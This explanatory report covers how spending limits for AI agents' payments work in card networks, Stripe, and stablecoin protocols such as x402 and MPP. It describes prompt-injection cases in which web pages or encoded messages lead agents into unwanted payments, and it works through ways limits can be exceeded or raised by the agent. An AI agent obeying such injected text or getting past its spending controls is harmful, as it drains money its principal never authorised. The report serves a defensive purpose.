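# Spending limits and budget controls in payment systems for AI agents

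## What is a spending limit for an AI agent, and what is it meant to prevent?

A spending limit for an AI agent is a rule that restricts how much the agent may pay, whom it may pay, how long it may make payments, or whose consent it needs. An agent here is software that uses an AI model to act on someone else's behalf. Since 2024, agents have increasingly made payments, and the card networks, payment processors and wallet developers that let them do so usually include spending limits in their products.

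Suppose a shop owner gives an agent $500 to build a small website for a new product line. The agent has to register a domain name, rent hosting, license some photographs and buy a translation. The owner is the principal, the person or organisation whose money the agent spends and who grants its authority. The registrar, hosting company, photo library and translation service are the payees. Each payment also needs approval, which could come from the owner on a phone, an automatic check by the owner's bank, or a program written by the agent's developer. Whether the $500 limit holds depends on which of them checks it, and on whether the check happens before the money is sent.

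### How the money moves

In a card payment, the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card, decides whether to approve the transaction. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator describes the steps. The merchant sends a request to its own bank, the acquirer, which passes it through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer. The issuer checks the account, sometimes asks for further authentication, and approves or declines. The merchant then receives the decision, and if the payment is approved, the acquirer pays the merchant the same day or later. According to *Card authorization explained*, a guide from the payment processor Stripe, the issuer checks that the card is valid and that the account has enough money or credit, and the whole exchange usually takes a few seconds. Someone other than the shopper therefore already compares the amount of a card payment with a limit, and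 card-based limits for agents can add further comparisons at that point.

The owner could simply give the agent a card number, but anyone who obtained the number from the agent could then try it at any shop. A payment token reduces this risk. EMVCo, the body that maintains technical specifications for card payments, describes the token as a unique value that replaces the card number and that may work only at one merchant, on one device or for one type of transaction. A thief who steals a token that works only at the photo library cannot use it to buy a laptop elsewhere. Such a token is one kind of delegated credential: a token, card number or signed message that lets an agent pay within set bounds without holding the principal's own account details. (AI companies also use "token" for the small units of text by which they bill for their models. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

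An agent can also pay with a stablecoin, a blockchain token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar, by transferring it from a wallet to the payee. PYMNTS's *Making Sense of Where Stablecoins Fit in the Issuer-Merchant-Acquirer Stack* contrasts these transfers with card payments. If a customer disputes a card charge, the issuer can start a chargeback, and the card network decides the outcome under set deadlines and rules of evidence. A transfer of USDC, a widely used dollar stablecoin, is practically irreversible once the blockchain confirms it. A limit on a stablecoin wallet therefore has to stop an unwanted payment before the transfer, whereas an owner whose card limit failed may still be able to dispute the charge, though they might not win.

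### What a limit can bound

Payment products use different names for their controls, but most limit one of seven things. The table applies each limit to the website project, using illustrative amounts.

| What the control bounds | A rule for the $500 project | What the rule alone still allows |
|---|---|---|
| One payment (per-transaction ceiling) | No payment above $150 | Any number of payments of $150 |
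| Spending in a period (period budget) | At most $100 a week | $800 over eight weeks |
| Lifetime spending (lifetime budget) | At most $500 in total | $500 spent on the wrong things |
| Money held (balance cap) | Never more than $200 in the wallet | Unlimited spending, if the wallet refills |
| Payees or categories | Only the four chosen suppliers | Any amount to those suppliers |
| Time | Authority ends after 30 days | Any amount before then |
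| Payments that need human approval | The owner confirms anything above $75 | Many payments of $74 |

Only the lifetime budget matches what the owner asked for. A per-transaction ceiling doesn't limit the total unless something also limits the number of payments. A period budget of *b* dollars over *n* periods allows up to *n* × *b*, so an owner who combines it with a lifetime budget of *L* can lose at most the smaller of *L* and *n* × *b*. If a $100 weekly budget resets at midnight on Sunday, the agent can spend $100 just before midnight and another $100 just after. A rolling window prevents this by always counting spending over the previous seven days.

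Real products mix these controls. In Stripe's *Adding payments to your LLM agentic workflows*, a user picks a $300 flight from a list and the developer then creates a virtual card with an all-time limit of $300, in effect a lifetime budget for a single purchase. VentureBeat reported that Visa's head of consumer products gave the example of a $500 ceiling for a hotel or an airline ticket. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced stablecoin wallets for agents in August 2026 with optional spending limits and a list of permitted merchants, according to Fortune (2026). However, InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out that these controls limit single payments, not sequences of payments. Our shop owner would need other software to track the total against the $500 limit.

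Which controls matter also depends on where the money is held. A prefunded wallet holds money set aside for the agent, so its balance limits the possible loss. A single $500 deposit with no refill works much like a lifetime budget. Under pull funding, the agent holds no money and each payment draws on the owner's account, so the owner relies entirely on the other rules to limit losses.

A balance cap limits how much an agent can hold at one moment, while a budget limits how much it can pay over a period. The difference is small for an agent that only buys things, but an agent that also sells can stay within every spending limit while its balance grows. This becomes important in an agent economy, a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade with one another. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground,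 lists "volume/value caps on agent-controlled wallets" among possible regulations. That wording could cover caps on either balances or spending.

### Prompt, code and payment system

The owner's $500 limit can be an instruction in the agent's prompt, a check in the developer's code or a rule that the payment system enforces. These give very different degrees of protection.

A spending limit written in the prompt works only if the model follows it and keeps a correct running total. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes a framework for limiting what agents consume, calls this soft enforcement, in which the agent sees its remaining budget in the prompt and regulates itself. Hard enforcement stops the agent from outside, between actions, and doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

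There is some experimental evidence on the difference between enforcing a budget and telling an agent about it, although it concerns text tokens and not money. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested coding agents under a cap on the tokens they could use, and varied separately whether the cap applied and what the prompt told the agent. Where the cap was tight enough to matter, the share of tasks solved rose with the cap, from 63.0% to 82.4%. Adding an uninformative sentence to the prompt raised the share by 7.2 percentage points, and a sentence stating the budget did no better. This suggests that stating a budget may change an agent's work less than one would expect, but the experiment measured tasks solved, not how often an agent with a shopping budget would overspend.

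A check in code is firmer. The developer's program adds up past payments and refuses any that would take the total above $500. The check can be very simple. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) found that a four-line counter kept a single agent under its cap in all 30 test runs. But the check depends on the program around it. *Concordat* (2026), which describes a library for building agents, reports that version 0.0.3 kept running after the dollar budget ran out. The next version fixed the bug, but the library still does not include model prices, so the application has to report the dollar amounts. And an agent with a browser and a usable card number could pay without going through the developer's check.

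When the payment system enforces the limit, the agent can only request a payment. The issuer or wallet provider then checks the amount, payee and date against rules stored outside the agent. This check does not rely on the model's judgement, so the provider refuses a payment that breaks the rules even if the model is confused or manipulated. Spark's *AI Agent Payment Authorization* argues that an instruction such as "never spend more than $100" is a suggestion that an attacker can override. Spark sells payment infrastructure and benefits from this conclusion, but the reasoning does not depend on its product.

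*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), makes a similar distinction for payment systems in general. According to Payment Expert (2026), agents in the note's model interpret what the user wants and coordinate the transactions, while authorisation and settlement follow fixed rules.

*APEX* (2026) tested a check of this kind, which runs before a payment settles, on agents that buy access to online services. Total spending was 27.3% ($150) lower than in the same set-up without the check. Only 52.8% of requests succeeded, which the paper attributes to deliberate blocking of over-budget requests, not system failure.

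A spending limit works independently of the model only if the agent cannot change it. If the owner leaves the agent logged in to the account where the limit is set, a determined or misled agent could raise it.

### The losses that limits are meant to contain

Repeated payment is the most ordinary of these losses. If the hosting company's confirmation never arrives, the agent may pay again, and then again. Munday (2026), in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, also on the Bank of England staff blog, explains that agents make this more likely because they may phrase a request differently each time or retry in unexpected ways, while payment systems produce the same result from the same input. Munday adds that whoever deploys an agent remains legally responsible for what it does.

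Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026. The cases come from public reports on the software-hosting site GitHub and concern bills for AI models and related services, not shopping. They show that the failure recurs across independently built systems, but not how common it is. Khan points out that a retry loop costing a few cents per attempt can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. A per-transaction ceiling does little to prevent this because each payment is small, but a period or lifetime budget stops the loop.

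An agent can also misread its instructions. The owner may mean $500 to cover everything, including tax and a year of hosting, but the agent may read it as $500 per supplier or sign up for a plan that renews every month. Stripe recommends that developers check each charge against what the user chose, and approve or decline it while the card request is still open. Limiting the card to the chosen amount adds a second check.

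Sellers can also exploit the agent. A registrar's page might contain text telling any AI system that a $300 "protection package" is compulsory. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that the model treats as an instruction. Spark describes an attacker who drained roughly $175,000 from an AI agent's cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker first sent a digital collectible that unlocked permission to make transfers, then sent an encoded message that a trading bot treated as a genuine instruction. A list of permitted payees would block a transfer to a stranger but not a payment to the registrar, which is on the owner's list, so the owner could still lose up to the remaining budget.

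A thief who copies an agent's card number or signing key can pay from another computer without involving the agent, so neither the prompt nor the developer's code can restrict the payments. Only the limits that the payment system enforces still apply. Expiry dates are particularly useful in this case because they limit how long the thief can use the stolen credentials, for example to an hour.

### From developer toolkits to shared standards

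The first products appeared within a few months of one another. SiliconANGLE's *AI payment processing startup Skyfire launches with $8.5M in funding* (2024) reported the payments startup's launch on 21 August 2024. Skyfire offered several of the controls in the table. According to PaySpace Magazine, customers put stablecoins in a wallet separate from their bank account and set limits per payment and per period, and any attempt to spend too much was sent to a person for review. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released AgentKit, a toolkit for building agents that act on blockchains, on 8 November. Coinbase's *Introducing AgentKit* (2024) promotes transfers and token swaps and does not mention spending limits. Stripe released its agent toolkit on 14 November, according to the company post reproduced by Crowdfund Insider (2024). The Letter Two's *Stripe Releases SDK Enabling Payment and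 Billing Capabilities for AI Agents* (2024) noted that Stripe called the toolkit "an early exploration" and advised developers to use it in test mode.

In April 2025, Mastercard and Visa both introduced ways for AI agents to make payments for ordinary cardholders. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced on 29 April, uses payment tokens made for agents and requires agents to register before they can pay (Mastercard, 2025). With Visa Intelligent Commerce, consumers set spending limits and merchant categories and can ask to approve certain transactions as they happen, according to VentureBeat.

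Much of the work in 2026 has gone into common standards. On 28 April the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body best known for its work on replacing passwords, took on Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, two specifications for recording what a user has authorised an agent to do. On 14 July the Linux Foundation (2026) opened a foundation for x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things over the web. The new foundation has 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Coinbase.

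Use has not kept pace with the membership lists. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's July briefing, notes that x402 volumes had "materially tapered off", which raised doubts about whether the early demand was organic. It also says that OpenAI had withdrawn a pilot.

The card industry is still working out how to pass along the principal's instructions. An issuer that does not know the money was for a website can enforce a $500 limit, but it cannot tell a sensible purchase from a mistaken one. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2 October 2026) reported that EMVCo was developing a way for participants in a card payment to see what the consumer had authorised, information they do not routinely exchange today.

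## How do card networks and payment processors limit an agent's spending?

Before an agent pays, Visa collects some of the cardholder's instructions, including an approved maximum amount, and compares the agent's later requests with that maximum. Payment processors such as Stripe give the agent a card or token that has its own limits. These arrangements differ in who chooses the amount and how closely the final charge must match it.

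### One purchase through Visa Intelligent Commerce

Suppose the shop owner wants the agent to license a set of photographs for at most $150 and pay with the owner's ordinary Visa card.

The owner first adds the card in the agent's app. The company that runs the agent sends the card details to Visa, which returns a token for that agent, and the company keeps a reference to the token instead of the card number. The bank that issued the card may ask the owner to verify their identity, for example with a texted code or a confirmation in the banking app. The owner then sets up a passkey, a login credential that stays on a phone or computer and unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Visa requires these steps once per card. If the passkey set-up fails, the agent cannot create a purchase instruction unless Visa has approved an exception. The company must also register the agent so that Visa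 can check the agent's signature when the agent requests payment details.

After the owner asks for the photographs and confirms the request with the passkey, the agent sends Visa a purchase instruction that contains the spending limit. According to Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), the instruction must include a description, an expiry time, a currency and an amount labelled "declineThreshold", here $150. Visa calls these terms a mandate. Other payment systems use that word for a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay, and under which conditions. The merchant's name and the quantity are optional, so an instruction can set a maximum price without restricting the agent to one shop.

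The agent now shows the owner some suitable photographs, and the owner picks a set and a card. The agent asks Visa for the payment credential only after the owner has chosen, and it must supply the merchant's name, web address and country and the total price. It passes the credential to the merchant through the checkout form or a direct connection between the two systems. The merchant then sends a normal authorisation request. Once the payment has gone through, the agent reports the result to Visa.

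Visa's product overview puts the steps in a slightly different order. A shopper called Julie chooses a pair of shoes and then uses her passkey to approve that purchase, whereas our owner approved a maximum before seeing any photographs. In both versions, a person chooses the product.

Visa describes two checks that could stop an over-limit purchase. The first compares the agent's credential request with the cardholder's instruction, and the second compares the merchant's later authorisation request with the credential request. If the photographs cost $180 and the cardholder's limit is $150, the agent's request for a $180 credential should fail the first check, before the merchant receives anything. If the agent requests a $150 credential but the merchant tries to charge $180, the second check finds the mismatch. Visa seems to make both checks itself, since it holds the instruction, which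 issuers do not routinely see.

It is unclear from the public documents who then refuses the payment. Visa could decline the merchant's request, or it could warn the issuer and let the issuer decide. The sample responses in the developer guide only cover requests that succeed or await the cardholder's authentication. It is also unclear whether several purchases under one instruction count towards one total. For example, an instruction can repeat weekly, and a $150 limit could apply to each week or to all the weeks combined.

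Checking the payee is harder than checking the amount. Visa says its system needs a way to match the merchant the agent names with the merchant identifier in the authorisation request. Without a reliable match, a credential meant for a photo library could work at another shop if the amount is within the limit. Visa still describes the product as under development, so these details may change.

The owner can raise or lower the threshold later, but the agent sends the new figure to Visa. Visa requires the request to include how and when the owner confirmed their identity, and the result, but doesn't require the passkey data itself. How well the passkey protects the limit from a misled agent therefore depends on what Visa checks after it receives the request.

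### Mastercard and American Express

Mastercard's Agent Pay also relies on registered agents and on tokens made for them, called agentic tokens. A token identifies the paying agent but does not by itself show how much the cardholder wanted to spend. That figure has to come from the issuer's account limits or from a record of the cardholder's instructions, which Mastercard's Verifiable Intent specification is meant to provide. Who refuses an over-limit purchase would depend on where the limit came from.

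A business that issues a card through Stripe can also have Visa or Mastercard create this kind of agentic token from it, according to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*. Any limits already set on the card should still apply to payments made with the token, whatever the network checks.

American Express was an early backer of Google's Agent Payments Protocol. It also issues most of its own cards, which may give it an advantage over Visa and Mastercard. It could hold the cardholder's instruction, see the merchant's request and decide whether to approve it, without passing the instruction to a separate bank.

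### Stripe's tokens and cards

Stripe's Shared Payment Token limits what a seller can collect. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent creates the token for one seller and sets a currency, a maximum amount and an expiry. The seller can then charge the customer without seeing the card number. If the agent gives the photo library a $150 token, the library cannot use it to charge $180. The agent can revoke the token at any time, and Stripe notifies both sides when the seller uses it or it expires. Stripe labels the service a private preview, so only selected businesses can use it.

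The token protects the owner much less from the agent than from the seller, because the agent chooses the maximum amount. Stripe expects this maximum to match the total price, but an agent that misreads the price or believes a false instruction on a web page can create a valid token for the wrong amount.

Issuing for agents puts the limit on the agent instead. A business can give each agent a virtual card with its own spending limits and restrict it to certain merchant categories. In Stripe's example, a travel agent's card works at airlines and hotels but not at restaurants or shops. Because the restriction covers whole categories, a card that works at one airline works at all of them. Stripe has a control for individual merchants, but its *Issuing spending controls* lists it as another private preview.

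Stripe first checks each purchase on one of these cards against the card's rules and declines any that breaks them. It sends the rest to the business's own program, which by default has two seconds to answer before Stripe applies the card's default rules. The program can use information that the card rules lack, for example to check that the merchant is the supplier on a particular order or that the agent has not tried an unusual number of purchases in a few minutes. It can decline a payment that the card rules allow, but it cannot approve one that Stripe has already declined.

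Several limits can apply at once, and spending must stay within the strictest one. A limit on a cardholder covers all of that cardholder's cards. A replacement card shares its limit with the card it replaces, so an agent cannot get a new budget by reporting a card lost.

If a business sets no spending limit on a new card, Stripe limits it to $500 a day, which allows $15,000 over 30 days. Stripe also applies a $10,000 limit to each authorisation. As the rule is worded, the daily default applies only when the business has set no limits at all, so a developer who adds only a $200 per-transaction limit may unintentionally remove the daily one. Category limits can also restrict less than a business intends. A $40 weekly limit on fast food does not limit other spending unless the business also restricts the categories in which the card works.

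### Link and the consumer's approval

Link is Stripe's consumer wallet, which stores people's cards and bank accounts for online checkout. Stripe launched a version for agents in April 2026, built on Issuing for agents. Hill, a product manager at Stripe, wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that at launch a person had to review each request before the agent received a credential. Hill added that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and decide when an agent could act without further approval.

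According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, an agent requesting a payment through Link states the amount, identifies the seller and explains the purchase in at least 100 characters. If the customer approves within 30 minutes, Link gives the agent a single-use credential. This may be a virtual card number, a Shared Payment Token or a token for checkouts that already accept Link. In Stripe's sample response, the virtual card expires 12 hours after the request.

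If shipping or tax added at the end of a checkout raises the total, the agent must ask the customer to approve the new amount. If Link cannot raise the amount, the credential stays valid for the original sum. Stripe also lets the agent attach a unique key to each intended purchase. When the agent repeats a request with the same key, Link returns its original response instead of opening a new request. This handles the lost confirmation described earlier, provided the agent reuses the key.

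Link tells customers that they approve only the proposed amount and remain responsible if the agent accidentally buys a different product. For example, an agent approved to spend $150 on photographs could buy the wrong ones.

It is less certain whether Link now offers budgets without approval for each purchase. In May 2026, Stripe's *Link CLI*, the page for a tool that connects agents to the wallet, said that users approve every purchase and that each request is capped at $500. When Meta connected its personal agent Muse to Link, Stripe announced that consumers would approve each transaction's total in the chat. On 23 November, Link's help page still said that each purchase required a fingerprint, face scan or passkey to ensure that a human approves the spending.

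By 2 December, Link was advertising on its product page, *Give your agent a wallet you control*, that customers could approve each amount or "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest". It probably introduced budgets shortly before that date, or earlier without updating its help page. Link has not explained on these pages how long a budget lasts, whether it can be restricted to certain sellers, or which agents can use it. Those details matter to a growing number of people. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reported in October that Link powered about 200 agents, up from about 70 in September.

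Link also applies limits that the customer does not choose. An agent can look up how much it has spent and how much it has left per transaction, per day and over thirty days, although some accounts lack one or more of these limits. Link varies the limits with the customer's purchase history and the agent, and does not raise them on request. The limits protect Link as well as the customer, and may be far above what a customer wants to spend.

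### Company cards, single-use and recurring

Businesses can also get agent cards from the companies that already manage their accounts and expenses. Mercury, which provides banking services to start-ups, introduced company cards for agents in August 2026, and the expense-management company Ramp also offers them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues for this kind of arrangement and calls it a mistake to assume that corporate agents will need their own money. A company card is a form of pull funding, so a high or missing limit can expose far more than one task's budget.

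The company then has to choose between a single-use card and one that stays open. A single-use card suits the photographs. Stripe cancels it automatically after use, so a thief who later finds the number in the agent's logs cannot buy anything with it. Single use doesn't restrict the size of the payment, though, so the owner still needs to add a $150 limit.

Hosting is different because the company charges every month. A single-use card would pay the first bill and fail at the first renewal, which could take the website offline. The owner may want the renewal to fail if the agent signed up for a free trial or mistook a monthly price for a one-off price. If the owner means to keep the hosting, a separate card with a monthly limit just above the bill is a better fit. If hosting costs $20 a month and the limit is $25, someone who steals the card number can spend at most about $25 a month until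 the theft is noticed. One card for all four suppliers would be simpler to manage, but its limit would have to cover all of them, which would increase the possible loss.

### When the total can pass the limit

A limit on a Stripe card can cover a single authorisation, a day, a week, a month, a year or the card's whole life, according to the software-tools company Tessl. Stripe starts every date-based window at midnight Coordinated Universal Time, which is 7 p.m. in New York during the winter. An agent could therefore spend one day's full limit just before the reset and the next day's just after it. Stripe calls the window a "rolling period" on its page for agent developers, which would rule this out, but the description of fixed start times is more detailed and probably more reliable.

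Stripe adds up spending on a best-effort basis and warns that a purchase may take up to 30 seconds to appear in the total. A person at a shop till would rarely notice the delay, but an agent can make several purchases in that time, and Stripe may compare each of them with a total that leaves out the others.

The amount can also change after approval, when the merchant captures (collects) the payment. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* explains that spending controls apply only to the authorisation. Once Stripe has approved the authorisation, the capture always succeeds, even if the business has since frozen the card. A tip or extra fee can therefore push the total past the limit, even though the authorised amount was within it. Capture usually follows within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days.

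Stripe does not specify whether a refund frees room under the spending limit, so the agent may not be able to spend the refunded money again in the same month. Stripe tries to link each refund to the original purchase, but it describes the matching as inexact. It sometimes links a refund to the wrong purchase or to none, though the money still comes back.

A business can recover some overcharges by disputing them. In an example from Stripe, a merchant gets approval for $75 but collects $92, and an agent or another program compares the two amounts and disputes the extra $17. The business has 110 days after the transaction clears to submit the dispute. But a dispute doesn't prevent the overcharge, and the business may lose.

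### Four purchases on one card

Suppose the shop owner gives the agent a Stripe card with a $200 limit per transaction and a $500 monthly budget. The agent tries to make four purchases that month, far enough apart for Stripe to update the total between purchases.

| Purchase | Amount | Spent so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting for a year | $180 | $0 | Approved; the total rises to $180 |
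| Large photo collection | $240 | $180 | Declined, because $240 is above the $200 ceiling |
| Translation | $190 | $180 | Approved; the total rises to $370 |
| Smaller photo collection | $150 | $370 | Declined, because the total would reach $520 |

The large photo collection would have fit within the remaining $320 of the budget, and it failed only because the payment was over the card's ceiling. The card would have allowed two payments of $120 if the seller had been willing to split the price. The smaller collection was under the ceiling but cost $20 more than what remained.

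Suppose the agent buys the translation and the smaller collection ten seconds apart. If Stripe has not yet added the $190 translation to its running total of $180, it calculates that the photographs would bring the total to $330 and approves them, although the agent has actually spent $520. If the translator then adds a $25 fee for extra words, the $215 capture also succeeds, despite the $200 ceiling. This brings the agent's spending to $545, even though Stripe's controls have worked as documented.

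The overrun could be larger with a faster agent. Let *S* be the total that Stripe has recorded, *B* the budget and *c* the ceiling. While the recorded total stays at *S*, any single purchase can pass if it is no larger than *c* or *B* − *S*, whichever is smaller. An agent that makes *k* purchases during the delay can bring its spending to

*S* + *k* × min(*c*, *B* − *S*).

Suppose an agent has a monthly budget of $500, recorded spending of $180 and a ceiling of $200 per purchase. In the worst case, it could make five $200 purchases before Stripe records any of them, bringing the total to $1,180. A low ceiling is therefore useful even when there is a monthly budget. With a ceiling of $50, five purchases could bring the total to no more than $430.

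The owner's developer can close most of this gap with a program that keeps its own running total. Stripe sends the program each request that passes the card's rules, so the program can decline the fourth purchase without waiting for Stripe to update its total. The program has to record each approval before it processes the next request, and it has to respond within two seconds. It cannot prevent the translator's late $25 fee, so the owner would also need to set the budget a little below the amount they can afford to lose.

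For the website project, the owner would also need to add an all-time limit, because the monthly budget gives the agent another $500 at the start of the next month.

### Who controls each limit

The limits differ most in who sets them. With Stripe's card limits and Link's approvals, the business or the consumer decides the amount, while the agent sets the maximum on a Shared Payment Token.

| Limit | Who sets it | Who enforces it | Who can revoke it | What it covers |
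|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa purchase instruction | The cardholder, through the agent | Visa compares the amounts; who issues the refusal is unclear | The cardholder, through the agent | One instruction, which may repeat; any running total is unclear |
| Shared Payment Token | The agent | Stripe | The agent | Payment to one seller, until the token expires |
| Limit on an Issuing card | The business that issues the card | Stripe, at authorisation only | The business | One payment, a period or the card's lifetime |
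| The business's own real-time check | The business | The business's program, at authorisation only | The business | Whatever the program tracks |
| Link spend request | The agent proposes an amount and the customer approves it | Link | The agent can cancel it; the customer can disconnect the agent | One purchase |
| Link's account limits | Link | Link | Link; the customer cannot raise them | One payment, a day or thirty days |

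## How do stablecoin wallets and machine-payment protocols limit spending?

Stablecoin transfers are hard to reverse, so a spending limit has to either apply before the agent's wallet signs the message that authorises a payment or cap the amount that the signature can authorise. The protocols that carry these payments mostly leave it to the wallet to enforce the owner's budget.

### How x402 charges for one request

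Suppose the shop owner's agent finds a translation service that charges one cent per product description. The service sells through an API, an interface that lets one program use another company's service, and charges through a protocol called x402 instead of a checkout page. The protocol is named after "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's designers reserved long ago but few servers used.

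Coinbase's *How x402 Works* describes the exchange, which begins when the agent requests a translation without paying. The server answers with the 402 code, the price, the payee's address and the kinds of payment it accepts. The agent's wallet signs a matching payment, and the agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached. The server then usually asks a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain for the seller, to verify the payment. If the payment is valid, the server translates the text and asks the facilitator to settle the payment by submitting it to the blockchain and waiting for confirmation. The server then sends the agent the translation and a record of the payment. The facilitator never holds the money, according to Cloudflare, and a seller can instead verify and settle payments itself.

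Prices can be very low. A weather service in a sample response from x402's *Payment Schemes* charges 1,000 of USDC's smallest units, or a tenth of a cent. Fireblocks, a company that safeguards cryptocurrency for businesses, explains that each signature covers a single transfer, so the seller cannot use it to keep charging. The agent can still sign new transfers, however, and if it gets stuck in a loop and sends the translation service ten one-cent requests a second, it spends $8,640 a day.

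The facilitator won't catch an overcharge, because it compares the payment with the seller's terms, not the owner's budget. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the facilitator never receives the buyer's own terms. If a translation service quotes $10 instead of one cent and the wallet signs, the payment is valid, so the limit has to be on the buyer's side.

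### Fixed prices and maximum prices

Under x402's "exact" scheme, the agent signs for a fixed amount. Under "upto", it signs for a maximum and the seller calculates the charge after doing the work. This suits a service whose costs depend on the length of the answer. In an example from Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, the buyer authorises up to $0.10, uses $0.04 worth of the service and pays $0.04.

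The signed maximum prevents charges above $0.10, but a seller can still overstate usage within that limit. The facilitator named in the payment can settle any amount up to the maximum. Fireblocks recommends that agents prefer the "exact" scheme when the owner cannot trust the web address or the text the model has read.

"Upto" also complicates budgeting. When a program checks the budget before signing, only the maximum charge is known. To avoid overspending, the program can count the full $0.10 until the seller reports the final charge, but an agent with many open requests could then reach its limit before it has spent that much.

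Coinbase created x402 but no longer governs it alone, because it handed the protocol over to the x402 Foundation at the Linux Foundation. PayPal became a premier member of the x402 Foundation on 10 November. EconoTimes' *PayPal Gains a Governing Board Seat at x402 Foundation* (2026) reported that membership lets PayPal appoint someone to the board that handles business oversight, marketing and the budget.

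### Many small payments from one deposit

Settling thousands of one-cent payments separately can be too slow or expensive. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) also starts with a 402 response, but it offers "sessions" for repeated payments to the same seller. Stripe wrote MPP with the blockchain company Tempo, according to Stripe's *MPP*. Amazon Web Services (AWS) added support for MPP and "upto" in August, according to its *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026).

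To open a session, the agent deposits stablecoins in a payment channel, a reserve on the blockchain between one buyer and one seller. With each request, the agent signs a voucher for the total that the seller may collect so far. The voucher is for $0.01 at the first translation, $0.02 at the second and $3 at the three-hundredth. The seller checks each signature without contacting the blockchain and occasionally submits a recent voucher to collect what it is owed. Since each voucher is for a running total, the seller gains nothing by submitting the same one twice. When either side closes the channel, the seller collects the final amount and the agent gets the rest of the deposit back.

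MPP's *Sessions* gives the example of an AI model that charges 0.000025 OUSD, a stablecoin on Tempo's blockchain, for each text token. A deposit of 10 OUSD would pay for 400,000 tokens.

The seller cannot collect more than the deposit, and the developer can set a maximum deposit in the agent's payment software. However, the maximum applies to each channel, not to the whole task. With a $1 maximum, an agent that opens channels with twenty sellers can commit $20. The agent can also top up a channel that runs low, so the developer needs to track total deposits separately.

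Within the deposit, the buyer relies partly on the seller not to overcharge. A voucher can authorise more than the buyer has used. Under MPP, sellers are supposed to collect only what they have recorded as spent, but a dishonest seller could claim the full amount of the voucher. The seller may also influence the size of the deposit. In the version of sessions on Abstract, another blockchain, the software uses the buyer's default deposit unless the seller suggests a different one.

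An agent that forgets to close a channel doesn't lose the deposit, but it can't spend the money elsewhere until the channel expires or the seller closes it. If the shop owner's agent has $20 in total and has $1 deposited with each of fifteen sellers, it has only $5 left for other sellers.

x402 has its own version of these channels. x402's *Batch Settlement* sets the default deposit at five times the maximum price of one request, so a one-cent service would receive a deposit of five cents. The developer can cap the deposit or turn off automatic top-ups. A buyer can also start a withdrawal without the seller's help, but has to wait for a set delay, which is one day in the sample code.

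### Balance, signing service or smart contract

The balance of a prefunded wallet limits the loss even if every other control fails. The owner has to trust that the stablecoin will keep its value and that nobody who can refill the wallet will do so. The balance caps spending only until the next top-up, although Fireblocks calls it a hard ceiling on what the agent can ever spend. If a company refills the wallet on a schedule, as Fireblocks also advises, the total the agent can spend depends on the size and number of refills. The agent's sales also raise the limit if buyers pay into the same wallet.

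A wallet's balance does not restrict whom the agent can pay. To control that, the owner can use a service that keeps the wallet's private key, the secret number used to sign payments. The agent asks the service to sign each payment, and the service first checks its rules on amounts, payees and dates. The owner must trust the service to protect the key, apply the rules correctly and stop outsiders from changing them. The rules also cover only transactions that go through the service. Circle, which issues USDC, warns about allowances, which are standing permissions for another address to withdraw tokens from a wallet. A spender who already has an allowance can use it without asking Circle, so a new spending limit would not stop the withdrawal.

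The owner can instead put the limit in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that controls the money in an account. The contract rejects any transfer that breaks its conditions, whether the agent, a thief or the seller submits it. The owner no longer relies on a company to apply the limit to each payment, but still has to trust the people who wrote the contract and choose the right conditions. For example, Coinbase's spend permissions let the owner of a smart-contract wallet allow a named spender to take up to a fixed amount of a token in each period, between a start date and an end date.

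A small wallet balance and a daily cap work well together because one can still limit losses when the other fails. If a thief logs in to the signing service and removes the daily cap, the balance still limits the loss. If the owner accidentally sends $5,000 to a wallet meant to hold $50, the daily cap gives them time to notice the mistake before the agent can spend it all.

### What four wallet services let an owner set

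Coinbase, Circle, Fireblocks and AWS all check payments outside the agent's own program. They differ more in the limits they offer.

| Service | Limits on the amount | Limits on the payee |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase Agentic Wallet | A maximum per call and per session | The agent can pay only x402 services |
| Circle agent wallets | Maximums per transaction, day, week and month | Optional lists of allowed or blocked addresses |
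| Fireblocks vaults | A maximum per transaction and per hour or day, plus the balance | An optional list of allowed addresses |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments | An optional maximum per session | None among the session limits |

The user of a Coinbase Agentic Wallet sets its limits on a screen that the agent cannot use. Coinbase also prevents the agent from adding funds or sending money to an arbitrary address, so if a web page instructs the agent to "return" $40 to a stranger, the payment should fail even if the agent attempts it. The agent can pay only x402 services, but this restriction is weaker than a list of chosen suppliers because a thief could set up an x402 service and charge for it.

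A second version of the wallet, which agents operate by typed commands, also lets them send money and trade tokens, according to Coinbase. Coinbase keeps the private key, enforces the spending limits before each transaction and screens for sanctioned or high-risk addresses. But an owner who only needs the agent to buy API calls gains little from these extra powers, which make it easier for an attacker to steal as much as the limits allow.

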